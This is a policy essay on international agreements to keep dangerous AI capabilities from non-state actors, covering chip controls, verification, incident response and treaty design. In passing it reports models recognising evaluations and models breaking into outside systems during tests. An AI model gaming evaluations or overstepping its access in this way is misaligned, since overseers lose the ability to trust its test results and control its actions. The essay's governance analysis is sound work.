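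Other states may also train powerful models later, as better methods reduce the compute required. An agreement that bound only the two states that now produce them would leave the others free to publish theirs.

Relatively few countries have large data centres or busy transit ports, so negotiators can start with them. But criminals can move almost anywhere, so a duty to investigate them has to apply to nearly every state. Producers could offer access to AI in exchange for safeguards, the UN Security Council could impose a duty on all states, or a coalition could grow by putting pressure on states that stay out.

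### Access in exchange for safeguards

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out such an exchange in detail, using two institutions modelled on nuclear ones. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor whether companies and states follow them, and help members use AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would let a state import advanced chips in large numbers only if it met those standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to inspections.

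Each state would first need its own regulator. Companies would tell the regulator before training a model with more than about 10^26 calculations, explain how they protect the weights, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. The Agency would then develop in five steps:

1. National AI institutes test the newest frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods, which also spares companies a dozen versions of the same test.
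3. Governments turn those methods into common standards at international summits.
4. The Agency monitors compliance from a distance, at first by checking that companies have published what they promised.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering.

The Secure Chips Agreement would start with a register that tracks every advanced chip from factory to scrapyard. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to set it up. Next, the last recorded holder of a chip would become responsible if it went missing, and auditors would make random checks. Manufacturers would then add security features, such as location checks or limits on how fast chips can exchange data, which would stop a buyer from linking them into a large cluster. Members would not refuse large sales to states outside the Agency until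 the last step. A state that began to comply could start buying again.

Saudi Arabia, for example, would have to create a regulator, track its chips, report how its largest data centres use them and eventually admit inspectors. In return, it would get a dependable supply of new chips, help with skills and infrastructure, and some assurance that its competitors were following the same rules. The supply is valuable because chips go out of date quickly, so a state can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

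The plan needs only five chip-supplying countries at the start, and it covers roughly one in 400,000 of the world's chips. But Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades, and the nuclear agency's template for inspection agreements came 13 years after the agency was founded. The institutions could protect later generations of models, but not the ones that developers will publish next year.

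The plan also targets states that want to train frontier models. A government that has few chips and a criminal gang operating in its capital would lose almost nothing by staying out of the plan. Belfield acknowledges that the approach becomes much less attractive if better methods greatly reduce the compute needed for training.

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of the rivalry between the two countries, Chinese anger about chip controls and American fear of espionage. An allies-only agency would leave out the country whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models. As Chinese chips improve, excluded states would also have another supplier.

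A simple formula shows which states would accept. Suppose that full access is worth A to a state, the safeguards cost it C, and it can get a share s of the same benefit without joining, from open-weight models, older chips or another supplier. Joining pays if

(1 − s) × A > C

Suppose C, what a state gives up by joining, is 10. A rich state that values access at 100 will join if it can get less than 90 per cent of the benefit elsewhere. For a poor state that values access at 20, the limit is 50 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but a country that mainly wants AI for its schools and clinics can probably get more than half the benefit from a free model a few months behind the frontier.

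Chips and models would therefore attract Gulf states more easily than the poor states where enforcement is often weakest. For poor states, producers would do better to pay for the safeguards. They could also offer things that a downloaded model does not provide, such as early access for cyber defenders and help from engineers in using it.

### A duty on every state

A Security Council resolution could bind states that would not join any exchange. Resolution 1540 already binds every UN member on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it does not cover hacking and does not yet cover dangerous AI models. A similar resolution for AI could require six kinds of national law.

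| Subject | What the law would require | What a poorer state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | A ban on using AI to seek weapons of mass destruction or attack essential services, and on paying for or assisting such attempts | A model law and trained prosecutors |
| Unpublished weights | Holders of dangerous models must protect the weights and report theft quickly | Very little, unless it hosts such models |
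| Customers | Companies that host powerful models or rent out AI chips must check who their customers are, keep records and respond to warnings | A few inspectors and a reliable company register |
| Trade in chips | Dealers need a licence to re-export advanced chips, and customs officers may stop suspicious shipments | Licensing staff and customs training |
| Biological materials | Companies that make DNA to order must screen both the sequence and the buyer | Screening software and a shared list of dangerous sequences |
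| Investigations | Police must preserve evidence at another state's request, and prosecute or extradite suspects | A contact point open day and night, and people who can analyse digital evidence |

Many countries already have some of these laws, especially against hacking. A new resolution would add the most by requiring governments to check customers and answer foreign requests for help. Governments would need to answer those requests quickly, because a company may delete the relevant records within weeks.

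The direct cost would be modest. If 60 poorer states each hired five more officials at $50,000 a year, salaries would total $15 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in four hours. Equipment and training would add to that. Keeping the staff may be harder than funding the posts, because banks can pay good digital investigators much more than the police can.

Resolution 1540's missing reports and understaffed committee suggest that a legal duty alone has limited effect. Such a duty would help most where a government is willing to act but lacks the means. It would do much less about Russia, which already has laws against hacking but rarely prosecutes gangs that attack foreigners. Russia could also veto any penalty.

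A vague law against "AI misuse" could also help a government jail its critics. The resolution should therefore define the crimes by serious physical harm or disruption, and require courts to protect the accused. That would be difficult to negotiate. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars published on EJIL: Talk!, found that at a UN meeting in July, the European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on AI on human rights law, while Turkey, Japan and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights.

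Some governments also objected in 2004 that the 15 members of the Security Council were making law for everyone else. The objection would be stronger for AI, since both producer states have a veto and could block any action against themselves. The two states would be more convincing if they passed the six laws at home first.

Peer review could put some pressure on states without involving the Security Council. Belfield mentions an alternative design in which an international body certifies countries, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. The task force examines whether each country's laws work in practice and publishes a list of countries that fall short, and banks then take more care with customers from those countries. Cloud companies could do the same with customers from states that ignore warnings about attackers. But listing a poor country would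 also hurt its law-abiding businesses, so the reviewers should offer help and set a deadline for improvement before they publish.

### A coalition that treats outsiders as a risk

The MIRI Technical Governance Team takes a harsher approach to states that do not join. The team is part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, likely to cause human extinction. The team's draft agreement would halt the development of superintelligence, a much larger aim than keeping AI from terrorists, but the draft and the team's commentary cover non-member states in unusual detail.

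The coalition would ideally include the United States, China and the countries that control the chip supply chain. Members would gather their chips in monitored data centres, so that outsiders could not secretly rent them. Members would also refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Their citizens could not fund, host, teach or equip forbidden research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large clusters.

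States that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. States that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services, other trade restrictions and visa bans. Any state that seemed to be building superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

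The commentary describes three difficulties. Members have to monitor even harmless outsiders, which is expensive for small countries with few intelligence resources. Companies outside the coalition can undercut members' companies, which have to pay for compliance and so have a reason to lobby against joining. A few emigrating researchers could also make an outside programme much more capable.

The team also admits that outsiders could keep improving chips and methods until they needed far less compute, and could in the extreme case cancel out the coalition's advantage. It expects this to take a state with little compute many years. If a forbidden capability requires R times the compute that an outsider has, and better methods reduce the requirement by a factor of g each year, the outsider catches up after

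t = ln R ÷ ln g years

With R at 100, that takes about four years if g is 3, the low end of Barnett's range, and just over one year if g is 60, the high end. Those rates reflect the work of researchers worldwide, and an isolated state would improve more slowly. At a factor of 1.5 a year, it would need more than 11 years. So "many years" is plausible, but only if the coalition's researchers stop publishing methods that outsiders could use.

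The advantage in compute also matters less against small groups, because a terrorist group needs only enough chips for one attack. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that states without many chips could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost, but a terrorist group does not have to compete on cost.

The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to states that defy a common rule, but both examples are discouraging. North Korea built its bombs despite crippling sanctions. American and Israeli attacks damaged Iranian nuclear sites, but the dispute over the attacks contributed to the failure of the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A coalition that bombed a data centre could similarly lose the cooperation of uninvolved states.

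To prevent proliferation, the coalition would do better to penalise governments for what they do than for failing to join. Indonesia, for example, might decline to sign because it distrusts Washington or cannot spare the officials. Treating it like North Korea would give it a reason to buy from suppliers outside the coalition and to ignore the coalition's police when they ask for help. Penalties make more sense against a government that knowingly supplies attackers or shelters them after a warning.

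The draft would let a technical body adjust the thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous, unless the coalition's council objected. This provision is worth copying in any agreement because it is fast enough to matter when open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones.

### What exists in 2026

None of the main international efforts on AI yet obliges a state to do anything about non-state actors.

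| Effort | Participants | Result so far | Duty about non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Advice on testing | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | A preliminary report | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | 163 national delegations | A summary of the discussion | None |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Four principles proposed by Britain | A principle about "bad actors", but no duty |

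The network of institutes comes closest to the early steps of Belfield's plan. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the member institutes as technical organisations. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

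Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July and completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Common methods would help governments agree on when a model is too dangerous to publish. But testers cannot promise that their country will arrest a hacker or inspect a shipment. China is also not a member of the network, and Kenya is the only African member. Inviting institutes from countries that host many data centres would be an inexpensive improvement.

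The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July. The summary of its *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports a warning from the co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, that science offers no guarantee against an AI catastrophe, including one caused by malicious users. The panel recognises the problem, but it only supplies evidence. Its annual reports are too slow to guide a restriction on hacking that may last three months, but the short briefs it plans on fast-moving issues could be more useful.

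Five days later governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had set up by consensus. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists development, infrastructure, human rights and child protection among the main themes. EJIL: Talk! found very little in the participants' statements about a forum to stop AI from endangering peace or security. The scholars writing there thought access to the technology was the recurring theme on which states might commit to something. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, would be a natural place to offer help with the six laws as part of that access.

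China also has its own forum. It held a conference and high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai in July, where Xi Jinping gave the main speech. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) lists the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand among the guests. Four months later the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Thailand because of the risk of diversion. A government in Thailand's position can choose between the two powers, and is unlikely to accept obligations from one without asking what the other will offer.

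Britain's proposal comes closest to addressing nonproliferation. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four principles that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants in a "Manchester Compact": human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good and stays "out of the hands of bad actors". Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. One reason for urgency is that Britain's cyber authority received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

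The Compact's weakness is that "bad actors" could mean anyone. G20 members could make the phrase useful by promising to secure unpublished weights, require customer checks for powerful models, and answer urgent requests from foreign investigators. Even then, a G20 declaration would not be legally binding. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not G20 members, and Trump has said he opposes global AI regulation.

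The timing is also a problem. The leaders meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Well before then, anyone will probably be able to download a model as good at hacking as today's best. Britain could ask willing members to adopt the three promises earlier and use the summit to bring in the others.

### The haves and the have-nots

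Many governments suspect that rules against dangerous AI will be used against them. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), from the main group of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and warns that the next divide will be over who can shape the technology as well as who has access to it. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argues that a few large economies cannot decide the rules alone.

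CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which two civil society coalitions say that AI has strengthened "neocolonial structures of development" and that American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. This puts China in an awkward position, since it speaks alongside developing countries at the UN while its companies own a good part of that capacity.

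Nuclear history strongly supports these critics. When members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended its original 25-year term indefinitely in 1995, the states without bombs gave up their best means of pressing the five nuclear powers to disarm. Nuclear suppliers later exempted India from their export rules, which suggested that a country with a powerful friend could get around them. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country can prosper without a bomb but may struggle to compete without good AI in its factories, banks and hospitals.

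Belfield accepts that the Secure Chips Agreement would invite the same criticism, but replies that chip controls already divide the world and the agreement would at least offer excluded states a way back in. That is true but unlikely to persuade those states, because the governments that would offer relief also imposed the controls.

A better argument is that poorer states would suffer badly from the attacks. A rich country can stockpile vaccines and can rebuild a hospital's computers within days, while a poor one may lack both the vaccines and the engineers. This gives poorer states an interest in preventing attacks, but no reason to accept rules they had no part in writing. Three concessions might make the rules fairer: shared benefits, a vote for poorer states and time limits.

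**Shared benefits** work only if they are large enough and hard to withdraw. The G77 asked for lasting support for universities, regulators and research centres, paid for by voluntary funding. Belfield describes a French proposal for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI. Split equally among the G77's more than 130 members, the fund would give each less than €4 million, enough for roughly 100 data-centre chips. Hosted access costs donors less, but the June 2026 shutdown showed that a government can end it overnight.

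The most valuable benefit may be one that needs no donor, a promise that developers can keep publishing any model below the danger threshold. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, told the Geneva meeting that open-source AI lets developing countries adapt the technology to local needs, according to Xinhua. Song also said that these countries lack the means to test models, audit them for security and set standards. Training their testers would address that gap and let them judge for themselves whether a restriction was necessary.

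**A vote** is harder to arrange. If every state had to agree, a single state could block a new threshold, as Russia has done with export controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement. If a simple majority decided, the United States and China could be outvoted and would probably ignore the result. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, has a similar imbalance among its members. A formal vote there passes only with the support of most members and of the members that contribute most of the money. An AI agreement could require the United States, China and most other members to approve a threshold or renew a restriction. Emergency measures would have to take effect before a vote.

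**Time limits** are the most convincing answer for hacking. If a restriction ends after three months, other countries get the same model only a little later than the producers do. The restriction has to end automatically unless its supporters win a vote to extend it. Making excluded states campaign for its repeal would repeat the mistake of 1995.

A time limit makes no sense for a restriction on help with designing a pandemic virus, since such a virus will be just as dangerous in ten years. This restriction can be fair only if it applies to everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better precedent than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it bans the weapons for all its members instead of allowing some to keep them. American and Chinese companies would have to refuse such help to their own citizens, and the two governments would have to promise not to use the models for weapons.

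Some inequality would remain even then, because the producers would still build models with dangerous abilities, if only by accident, and would know what those models could do months before anyone else. Testers from Kenya, Brazil or India could work inside the American, Chinese and British institutes and learn the results at the same time as their hosts. The host governments would worry about leaks, but they could share test results without sharing the weights or the most dangerous answers.

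## Checking compliance and responding when a control fails

A tester at a foreign institute can find out what a model can do, but not how well the developer guards the weights, whether a shipment of chips reached its buyer, or whether an undeclared model is running in another city. Each promise in an agreement therefore needs its own check, and governments need to decide in advance how to respond to violations.

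### What an inspector could check

The checks below run from those that inspectors could carry out now to those that nobody knows how to do reliably.

| Promise | Best check | Readiness | What the inspected party gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer had the model tested before release | Repeat the main tests and compare the published file with the tested one | Feasible now | The model's abilities, some weeks early |
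| Declared chips are where the owner says | Site visits, live video and requests to return a chip | Feasible now | The size and layout of the site |
| The developer guards its weights | Read access logs and attempt a break-in | Feasible for a trusted auditor, hard for a rival | Its defences and their gaps |
| A data centre does only permitted work | Power and billing records, later meters inside chips | Rough checks now, precise ones years away | Customers' names, and possibly training methods |
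| Researchers keep to agreed limits | Whistleblowers, interviews and automated review of code | Partly feasible at known companies | Research plans, unless software does the reading |
| Nobody runs an undeclared site | Satellites, sales records and spying | Unsolved for small sites | Commercial records, and whatever spies find |

Testing before release is the easiest promise to check because testers can do much of the work through hosted access. The American order of June provides a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). But the government kept its framework for these reviews confidential, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish it. Without it, a foreign government may learn that a review took place but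 not what it covered. Test results are also limited evidence. A good score shows that a model has an ability, but a poor score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that models increasingly recognise tests, and that evaluators have no methods that reliably allow for this.

For chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection as relatively established. In one version, the auditor directs a live tour of the data centre from abroad, which makes it harder for the operator to show only what it has prepared. A newer idea is to demand, at short notice, that the buyer send back a particular chip, which a buyer who has resold it cannot do. Chips that report their own location could cover the time between inspections.

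An auditor can judge whether a company meets a given security level for its model weights, but cannot prove that no extra copy exists. The full audit report would be very useful to a thief, so a rival government should see only the verdict, the date and the level tested. The auditor should be one that both governments accept.

Finding out what a data centre is doing is harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Meters inside chips could count calculations, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and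 another four years to become widespread. If work started now, inspectors could rely on them between 2032 and the end of 2034.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a way to avoid relying on the chips. The method would record digital fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster, using equipment that does not need a processor trusted by both countries. The fingerprints would let inspectors confirm later that the operator had not altered its records.

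None of these methods would show whether a customer was asking for help with a vaccine or a weapon. Only someone who reads the requests can tell, and foreign inspectors should not read millions of private conversations. The host can screen requests itself, as many companies do. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, it is much harder to prove to outsiders that the screening covers every chip.

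*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks whistleblowers and intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects that break limits on research. It suggests copying an American financial regulator that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for an informant's family could also help. At known companies, an AI system could read the code and report only whether it breaks a rule, which would protect trade secrets. This would work only if the company could not deceive the system or hide code from it.

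Surprise inspections are a less encouraging precedent. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. An AI agreement should make some short-notice visits routine, so that asking for one is not taken as an accusation.

Hidden sites are the largest gap in checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that if dangerous work came to need far fewer chips, inspectors could still ensure compliance at monitored sites and track new chips, but could no longer find hidden sites. It cites counts by Epoch AI, which identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them and attributed about 1.1 million others to China.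 The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would draw less than 1 per cent of that and could sit in an ordinary office building.

### Sampling 300 chips out of 100,000

Suppose that a data centre has declared 100,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 99 per cent chance of being a chip that is still there, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

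1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

The same sample would work equally well at a site with a million chips if 1 per cent were missing, because the chance of detection depends on the share missing. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large diversion than a small one. If the operator of the smaller site had sold only 30 chips, enough for a small group, the inspector would notice about 9 per cent of the time. To restore the 95 per cent chance, the inspector would have to check about 9,500 chips.

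A missing chip does not prove a sale either. An honest site with 1 per cent of its chips away for repair would fail inspection as often as the dishonest one, so the inspector has to confirm repairs with the manufacturer.

False records can defeat the check. An operator that received 100,000 chips but declared 99,000 could sell the other 1,000 and pass every inspection, because the inspector samples only from the declared list. Counterfeits weaken the check less. If the operator replaced 900 of the 1,000 missing chips with older ones carrying copied serial numbers, and the inspector could not tell, only 100 would appear to be missing and the chance of detection would fall to 26 per cent. Inspectors can compare the list with the manufacturer's sales records and ask each sampled chip to identify itself with a secret key stored in it.

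Sampling cannot find chips at an undeclared site, even when the records are accurate. A dealer might send 1,000 chips straight to a warehouse, so that they never appear on any data centre's list. They would draw about one megawatt, a tenth of what satellites reliably detect. If only 40 per cent of diverted batches came from inspected sites, the overall chance of catching one would be 0.40 × 0.95, or 38 per cent. Checking more chips could never raise that above 40 per cent, but tracing sales and paying informants could.

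### The audits six American companies promised

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, including in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should assess it, and an independent committee of the board should oversee both.

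The accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then accepted:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms the internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

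Other governments could use these audits as evidence that American developers are careful. A Chinese official who doubts Anthropic's own account of its safeguards might trust an outside auditor's more, especially if the auditor reported failures as well as successes. Beijing could also ask Chinese companies to hire auditors on similar terms, which would give Washington audits to compare with the American ones.

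So far the promises are weak evidence. They are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Each company also chooses and pays its auditor, and neither the accord's four layers nor the new deadlines require it to publish the findings. Amazon and Microsoft, which host other companies' models for large numbers of customers, are not among the six companies.

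The audits may also miss what foreign governments most want to know, which is whether a thief could copy the weights or a banned customer could return under another name. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as wanting controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Those controls respond to the year's incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests, and auditing them would not answer either question.

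The audits would be much more useful abroad if each auditor published a short statement. The auditor could disclose which models it examined, whether it tested weight security and customer checks, and how many serious problems remain, none of which would help an attacker much.

### Signs that a layer is failing

Audits and inspections happen only occasionally, so governments also need indicators they can monitor continuously. These indicators follow the four layers of cooperation, starting with developers and their own governments and moving outwards.

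| Layer | Early sign | Sign that the control has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and their governments | Companies report incidents late or leave auditors' findings unrepaired | Private weights turn up outside the company |
| Allies | Smuggled chips sell for little more than legal ones | A buyer refused in one country obtains the same chips through another |
| The United States and China | Test messages go unanswered, or a developer publishes before agreed tests finish | A model above the danger threshold stays on sale after a warning |
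| Other states | Police reply to requests only after companies have deleted the records | The same group keeps attacking from the same country after warnings |

The price of smuggled chips deserves more attention than it gets. A large premium means buyers have trouble finding chips, while a falling one means either smuggling has become easier or demand has dropped. Investigators can often learn prices from dealers long before they can trace a shipment.

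A year with few or no reported incidents may mean that the controls work, that attackers have not yet tried, or that attackers are running private copies of models that no host can monitor. Governments should be most suspicious when a company or country that used to send reports stops sending them.

### Responding to four kinds of failure

After a theft of model weights, the developer should tell its government within hours, even if it does not yet know who stole them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American task force on AI has warned companies against delayed notification and plans a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Once notified, the government should tell other countries what the stolen model can do, using the US–China incident channel to reach Beijing.

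The developer should also give software makers and operators of essential services immediate access to the same model. The flaws it finds are the ones the thief is likely to find, so defenders should repair those first. Download sites and cloud companies can block exact copies of the stolen file, though a thief can get around this by changing a few of the weights. Police should look for buyers as well as the thief. If a foreign government stole the weights, arrests are unlikely. Privately threatening that government with sanctions if it passes the model on may do more good than accusing it publicly.

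Once a developer has published a dangerous model, other people already have copies. Large hosting companies can still stop running it and download sites can remove it, which would keep it from people who lack the hardware or skill to run it themselves. If the danger is hacking, software makers should publish emergency fixes and help customers install them. If the danger is biological, governments should alert hospitals, as well as companies that make DNA to order so that they can screen orders more strictly. Officials should announce as little as possible about the model's most dangerous ability, because a detailed warning would attract people who want to misuse it. Sanctions on the developer make sense if it skipped agreed tests or hid a bad result, but punishing a company that followed the rules would discourage others from submitting their models.

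When chips go missing, the first calls should go to the seller and to customs officers along the likely route, because chips are easiest to recover while they are in transit. The seller should stop deliveries to the buyer and related companies the same day and withdraw software updates and repairs. The chips would keep working, but less reliably as they aged. A two-week deadline for requesting the seller's records would prevent a delay like the one in the Megaspeed case. Sanctions should also cover the dealers and shipping agents, because they can easily set up another front company.

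When a group uses AI in an attack, the victim has to restore its systems while others find the source. If the group uses a hosted model, the host should save the records, which investigators will need as evidence, before closing the accounts. It should then immediately send the group's payment details to other hosts. If the group runs a private copy, police have to go after its rented servers, internet addresses and money. Software makers should fix whatever flaw the group used and tell organisations abroad that run the same software. Sanctions on a government that shelters the attackers should wait until investigators are reasonably sure who the attackers are, which may take weeks.

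### Filing response plans in advance

These responses depend on companies and agencies that may never have spoken to one another. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and include little about working with others when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry as a remedy.

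A public authority would write a set of scenarios, such as a theft of model weights. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a dated plan, in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, then test the plans in exercises.

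Suppose that, under their plans, a developer will report a theft within 24 hours, a cloud company will search for the stolen file only with a court order, and a power company will need ten days to install emergency fixes. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they could leave the grid exposed for 11 days and delay the search until a judge signs an order. The authority could point this out before a theft, while the companies still have time to prepare a standing order and a faster repair team.

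Companies have little reason to spend money on plans that mainly protect other people. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. A company could also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, to make it harder for companies or officials to shape them for their own benefit.

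The registry could still fill with impressive plans that nobody intends to follow. The scenarios might not cover the crisis that actually happens, or participants might become less careful because they had filed a plan. Exercises are the best test of whether the plans would work, particularly if they start without warning at a weekend. An attacker could also use the plans to learn where the defences are slow, so only the authority and the participants should see the details.

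Mengesha considers a worldwide registry unrealistic for now and would start with national or bilateral registries whose procedures can later fit together. The United States and China could exchange only the parts of their procedures that cover notification, such as who will call, how soon and about what.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a much harsher response to a rival's dangerous project. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one great power tries to dominate the others with AI, or risks losing control of a very powerful system, its rivals sabotage the project. Each power expects this, so it does not try.

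The sabotage would escalate in steps. A government would begin by spying on the developer, then secretly interfere with training, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They also propose putting large data centres far from cities and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

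*Superintelligence Strategy* excludes small groups from its argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It says that MAIM works only if the capabilities it covers stay with "rational actors", which is why it combines MAIM with nonproliferation. Even a rational gang would be hard to deter with threats of sabotage. A government has to find a project before it can sabotage it, and a gang with a few dozen chips has no large building to spot. Destroying those chips would not destroy other copies of the model.

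A small group also has much less to lose. If a state has a $50 billion data centre and a 90 per cent chance of losing it to sabotage, its expected loss is $45 billion. If a gang has $2 million of equipment and a 5 per cent chance of losing it to discovery, its expected loss is $100,000, which one successful extortion could easily cover. These figures are illustrative, but no plausible threat to the gang's equipment would change the result. The threat of arrest is a better deterrent for criminals, though not for a terrorist who expects to die.

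Governments could instead threaten a state that shelters or supplies the group. That might work against a small country whose officials control the attackers, but it would be dangerous against Russia and unfair to a government that does not know the attackers are there.

Preparing for sabotage can also spread the capabilities that nonproliferation is meant to contain. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing a rival's model weights as one covert step, and each theft creates another copy to guard. Hacking tools can also leak. In 2017 someone published a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack, which the US government blamed on North Korea, used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

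MAIM might still help indirectly if fear of sabotage led the United States and China to accept inspections. But the inspectors would look for huge training projects, and an agreement to keep AI from terrorists would need its own checks on model weights, customers and publication.

### How an agreement should end

An agreement that outlasts the danger will lose support, and one that ends too early may release the capability it was meant to contain. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares earlier weapons and environmental treaties and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its aim. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

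Finke judges possible conditions for lifting the restrictions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state and how well similar conditions have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify but may arrive while the danger is still serious, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race ahead. Waiting for a period without AI incidents sounds more sensible, but the restrictions might be what is preventing incidents, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause one.

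The paper recommends a five-year term for an agreement limiting the compute used to train new models. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If members still disagreed at the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

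Those periods are too long for a restriction on hacking that may last only three months. A restriction on help with pathogens should loosen only when defences improve, for example when countries can detect a new outbreak early and produce a vaccine within weeks. Members could test that in an exercise, which would take longer than checking a date but give them much more information about the danger. The duties to guard weights and report thefts should continue after either restriction ends, because they will apply to the next model too.

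Withdrawal needs stricter terms than Finke's four months alone, because a government could give notice and let its companies publish a restricted model the day it left. Members should agree that restrictions already in force continue to bind a departing state until they expire, and that it may never reveal what its inspectors learned. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and left ten years later with nuclear facilities it had built as a member. An AI agreement could make software support for chips supplied under it conditional on continued membership, so that a state that joined for the hardware would lose that support if it left.

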